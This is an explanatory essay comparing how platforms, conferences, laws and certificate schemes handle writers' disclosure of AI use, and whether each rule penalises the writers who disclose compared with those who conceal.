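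Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit archive of fan fiction, allows AI-generated stories. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), which runs the site, explains in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it wants to preserve as many fan works as possible, not only the best. Posting many AI stories in a short time may break its spam rules. In that statement, OTW doesn't ask writers to disclose AI use. According to AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ*, nobody checks stories before they appear, and volunteers investigate only those that someone reports.

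A writer on AO3 can disclose AI help by adding a tag. AO3 (2025) explains how readers can exclude every story with a particular tag from their search results, though its examples are about other subjects. The site doesn't punish a writer for tagging her story, but readers who exclude the tag won't see it in their results.

One commenter on OTW's statement defended allowing AI stories on AO3. The commenter argued that people would post them untagged if they were banned, whereas permission gives writers no reason to hide their use of AI and lets other readers filter the stories out. But the filter does give writers a reason to hide it, because leaving the tag off breaks no rule and lets a story reach readers who would have avoided it.

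Other commenters supported a petition to ban AI works but wanted the ban enforced without detectors or reports from readers. They feared that a reporting tool would help people harass writers. Instead, they suggested a checkbox for writers to confirm that a human wrote the story, which would rely on writers' honesty.

### Labels on discussion forums

LessWrong requires writers to put the AI-written parts of a post in a separate block headed with the name of the AI model. It counts text as AI output if AI wrote it and a person then edited it, or if a person wrote it and AI substantially revised it. Light editing by AI doesn't count, and neither do facts or arguments found with AI's help, as long as a person writes the sentences. One moderator counted rewriting several sentences in a row as substantial revision, but not changing a few scattered ones.

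LessWrong automatically rejects a post if its detector finds too much AI text outside these blocks. An established member who complies can publish AI text, but readers may skip it. One commenter admitted to mostly skipping the blocks. A newcomer has less to gain from complying, because moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that consists mainly of AI blocks.

One writer, who had published several popular posts, objected to the rule. This writer dictates a draft, has a model tidy it in the writer's own style, and then edits the result. The writer thought a block would look like a warning to ignore the post, and would have broken the rule or published elsewhere rather than use one. Moderators replied that the detector wouldn't have flagged any of the writer's popular posts, and that tidying up dictation is fine if the editing is light.

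One moderator also said that writers who used AI heavily but stand behind every statement can privately ask the moderators, before publishing, for permission to leave out the block. This protects a careful writer from readers' assumptions, but only if the moderators trust her. Readers then rely on the moderators' judgement without knowing it.

The blocks may not inform readers very well. Several commenters couldn't tell where the AI text began or ended, because the main difference was a change of font. One who read the site through a news reader couldn't see the blocks at all. More obvious blocks would inform more readers, but would probably also make writers more reluctant to use them.

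In July 2026, the EA Forum stopped requiring writers to disclose AI text themselves. Some members had disclosed AI help that the rule didn't cover, such as help with research. Others had posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The moderators were already using the AI detector Pangram to settle doubtful cases and found it very accurate, so they decided to label posts based on its score.

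A post now gets either no label or one of three, which mark the text as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Writers can save a draft to see which label it will get, and can ask the moderators to change it.

Under this system, a writer doesn't lose readers by being more honest than others, because two posts with the same amount of AI text should get the same label. But the label describes only the wording, not the work behind it. Writers can also test their drafts, so a dishonest one can keep rewording a post until the label disappears.

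### Research conferences

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, recently stopped requiring authors to disclose AI help with writing. In May 2025, ACM still told authors to disclose their use of generative AI in the acknowledgements, including when they were in doubt. It exempted basic tools for spelling, grammar and translation, but acknowledged that these were becoming harder to distinguish from generative AI.

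ACM's 2026 policy requires authors to describe AI's role in the research itself, such as in producing data, code, analysis or figures, but lets them use it for writing without saying so. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a general co-chair of an ACM conference, explains that authors remain responsible for the whole paper, whoever or whatever wrote it. Like the cardiology journal JACC, ACM protects authors who use AI for their prose by not requiring them to disclose it.

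The co-chair, who openly campaigns for automating research, would also drop special disclosures of AI use in research, because AI is now built into code editors, spreadsheets and reference managers. The co-chair would rather have researchers publish detailed records of how they got their results, including failed experiments and discarded findings. Other researchers would learn much more from such records than from "we used AI", though keeping them would take far more work. The post ends with a disclosure that an AI wrote most of it in about an hour.

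ACM's choices affect many other conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi examined 65 leading computer science conferences in the first half of 2026 and found that 35 had a policy on disclosing AI use, 21 of which cited or copied ACM's. A conference that copied ACM's old wording onto its own website could keep asking for disclosures that ACM no longer requires.

Many policies are also vague. Two other large societies, AAAI and IEEE, tell authors to disclose any use of AI but give little guidance on when or where. None of the four societies Mohapatra and Pruthi examined specified what details a disclosure should contain. A cautious author may therefore report every small use and risk a penalty that less cautious authors avoid. Authors who report too little can claim they misunderstood the rules.

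The machine-learning conference ICLR has made its disclosure rule more specific. For 2026, it required authors to disclose any use of a large language model and warned that it could reject their papers without review if they didn't. For 2027, its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit, and divides common tasks into two lists.

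| Disclosure required | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|
| Generating artificial data | Drafting parts of the paper |
| Proposing or refining hypotheses | Editing for readability |
| Helping with mathematical proofs | Creating or editing code |
| Implementing methods | Finding or summarising literature |
| Interpreting results | Creating or changing figures |
| Translating | Suggesting a structure or title |

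An author can therefore have AI draft the paper without disclosing it, but must disclose using AI to translate a paragraph. The lists also overlap, because implementing a method in machine learning usually means writing code, but they are much clearer than an instruction to disclose "any use". ICLR's sample statement also lists the required tasks for which the authors did *not* use AI, so someone who follows it can't hide an AI-generated hypothesis just by not mentioning it.

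Authors seem to disclose more than they have to. Leysen and colleagues sorted 159 of the 2027 statements by AI's largest role. In 61 of them, AI had only helped with tasks such as polishing, translation, formatting and literature searches, most of which ICLR doesn't require authors to disclose.

Reviewers can read the statement as part of the paper, and ICLR's policy has no instructions on how to treat it. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that this problem is general, because guidance for reviewers has covered how they may use AI themselves but not how they should interpret an author's disclosure. Authors who honestly fill in a well-designed form can therefore still lose marks because a reviewer dislikes AI.

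Disclosure can't protect an author if the rule bans the use she discloses. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. An author who disclosed an AI draft would have been admitting to breaking the rule. After running the submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector, NeurIPS announced that it would reject 178 of them (18.4%) without review. It asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123 (12.7%).

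These percentages imply about 967 submissions. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human-written paper in a thousand, the rate it seems to have had for newspaper opinion pieces, we would expect about one false flag among them. The error rate could be higher for academic prose, though NeurIPS says it checked for this. The 123 authors could at least defend themselves, but drafts and notes are weak evidence.

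### Laws in Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule covers an article about an election, but not a novel, a private apology or, in most cases, an essay about a divorce.

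The Act also exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can publish an AI draft about an election without a label if an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility. If a website automatically publishes AI summaries of election news that no one has read, the person who runs it has to disclose that the summaries are AI-generated.

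The Act doesn't define "human review", so it's unclear whether an editor who only skims an article has reviewed it. A voluntary code of practice is meant to help publishers comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, those relying on the exception would keep a record of who was responsible and when they approved the text. Such a record would make it harder to invent a review after a complaint, but it wouldn't show how carefully anyone had read the article.

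In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the EU AI Act's other duties. One proposal would give companies with AI systems already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it would not delay the duty on people who publish AI text. Breaking that duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Smaller companies face whichever limit is lower.

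The exception for reviewed text lets publishers who check their work avoid the disclosure penalty by saying nothing, but it could make things worse for those who disclose anyway. If most publishers label only what the law requires, readers may learn to take a label as a sign that nobody checked the text. A newspaper that labels a reviewed article would then need to add that an editor had approved it.

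Some news services have similar exceptions. Apple tells publishers on Apple News to label articles generated by or with AI, unless a journalist wrote the article and checked all the information. Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy* recommends that publishers report AI use. Microsoft may demote or remove articles that it suspects nobody reviewed and can suspend or drop the publisher. Its stronger penalties are therefore for failing to check AI text rather than for using AI.

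China's rules, in force since September 2025, cover far more text and have no equivalent exception for editorial review. AI service providers must add hidden marks to the file's data and, in certain cases, visible labels. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms check for the hidden marks and, if they find one, tell readers that the text is AI-generated. If they find no mark but the writer declares AI use, they tell readers that the text *may* be AI-generated. If they find neither a mark nor a declaration but detect other traces of AI, they can label the text as suspected AI content.

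A writer in China who discloses AI use therefore gets a label, but a slightly less damaging one than "suspected". The hidden marks make AI use harder to conceal when a writer uploads a file straight from an AI service. They are less useful for prose, because she can copy the words into a new document without the file's data.

### Tools for writing and reading disclosures

Even honest writers may struggle to remember or describe what AI did. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) developed an online form that turns academic authors' answers about their AI use into a disclosure statement. They based it on publishers' policies, 100 recent publications and design sessions with 11 people. They then had 31 authors each write one statement with the form and one without.

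Statements written with DAISY were on average 127 characters longer, about one extra sentence, and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors preferred these statements if they could edit the text the form produced. Authors also felt no less comfortable disclosing, which surprised the researchers because a more complete statement reveals more that readers might dislike.

This suggests that some incomplete disclosures result from poor forms rather than a wish to hide anything. But the study was small, and it measured how authors felt about their statements, not how reviewers responded to them. Authors also can't report what they have forgotten, even on a good form. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had written with AI often couldn't remember a week later whether an idea or sentence was their own. Authors would probably give more accurate answers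 if they filled in the form while still working on the paper.

Other people are trying to standardise how websites display disclosures. Weekly (2026) proposed a new attribute for HTML, the code used to build web pages. A publisher could use it to label a whole article or one part of a page as "none", "ai-assisted", "ai-generated" or "autonomous". A news site could then mark a human-written article as "none" and the AI summary beside it as "ai-generated".

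A discussion group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, took up the idea and held its first public meeting in May 2026. According to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, hosting the group doesn't mean endorsing its work, so the attribute isn't yet a web standard. The group hopes the attribute will help publishers comply with Article 50 of the AI Act.

When Weekly circulated the proposal, the researcher Fabien Gandon asked what incentive publishers would have to use it, apart from European regulation. They may well have an incentive not to use it. If browsers could read the attribute, someone could write a program that hides every passage marked as AI-generated, and publishers who marked their pages honestly would lose readers to those who didn't. Readers also couldn't tell from the attribute whether a label is true, because a publisher can mark any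 text "none".

### Certificates for human writing

Certificates let writers advertise that they didn't use AI. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its "Human Authored" certificate in January 2025. An author declares that a person wrote the book, though minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar, are allowed. She can then print a logo on the cover, and readers can look up the book in a public database.

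The certificate still depends on the author's word, because the Guild doesn't watch anyone write. It is more credible than an ordinary statement that no AI was used, because the author has to sign an agreement to use the logo and the Guild can act against her if she lied. That deters authors who fear being caught, but not those who are confident that nobody could prove they used AI.

Books by People, a British company, certifies publishers instead. It asks them how they work and checks a sample of their books. This can show that a publisher has no procedure for asking its authors about AI, but a novel outside the sample might still contain AI text that neither the company nor the publisher knows about.

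A certificate might help an author whose readers already suspect AI use, such as people browsing self-published books. It doesn't help a writer who used AI and disclosed it, and it may hurt her if readers start to prefer certified books. The divorce essayist couldn't honestly claim one for a memoir written the same way, because the chatbot did more than correct her grammar. Amazon wouldn't ask her to declare the chatbot's help, so her book would carry neither a certificate nor a disclosure.

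### What happens to writers who comply

Hardly any evidence shows how these rules affect the writers who follow them. The main exception is ICLR, where AI reviewers didn't detectably mark down papers for disclosing light help, but nobody seems to have run the same test with human reviewers. No one appears to have published data on whether disclosure loses writers readers or income on Medium, Amazon or AO3, or on how the European duty has affected publishers in its first four months. Nobody seems to have tested whether the certificates affect book sales either.

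The EA Forum could measure the effect of its labels fairly easily by comparing posts just above and just below the boundary for "partly AI-written". These posts contain almost the same amount of AI text, but only those above the boundary have a label. If the labeled posts got clearly fewer votes, the label would be the likely reason. Writers who reword their drafts to avoid a label would weaken the comparison, so the moderators would need to use the scores of first drafts.

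The table compares how each rule treats the two kinds of writer.

| Rule | Writer who discloses | Writer who conceals | Does it protect disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Can't earn from AI-generated text or get Boost | If caught, reaches only followers and may lose payments | Partly, through wider distribution |
| Amazon | Shoppers didn't see the answer when the rule began | May lose the book or account | Partly, by hiding the answer |
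| Archive of Our Own | Readers can filter out the tag | Breaks no disclosure rule | No |
| LessWrong | Readers see a labelled block | Detector may reject the post | Only if moderators waive the block |
| EA Forum | Gets the label that the detector assigns | Gets the same label | Yes, compared with concealment |
| ACM, AI help with writing | Has nothing to disclose | Breaks no rule | Not needed |
| ACM, AI help with research | Reviewers see it in the methods section | Breaks the policy | No |
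| ICLR 2027 | Reviewers and the public see it | May face rejection | No |
| NeurIPS position papers | Admits a breach if AI drafted the paper | Faces rejection if detected | No |
| EU, unreviewed public-interest text | Readers see a disclosure | May face a fine | No |
| China | Readers see a "may be" label | May get a "suspected" label | Slightly, through milder wording |
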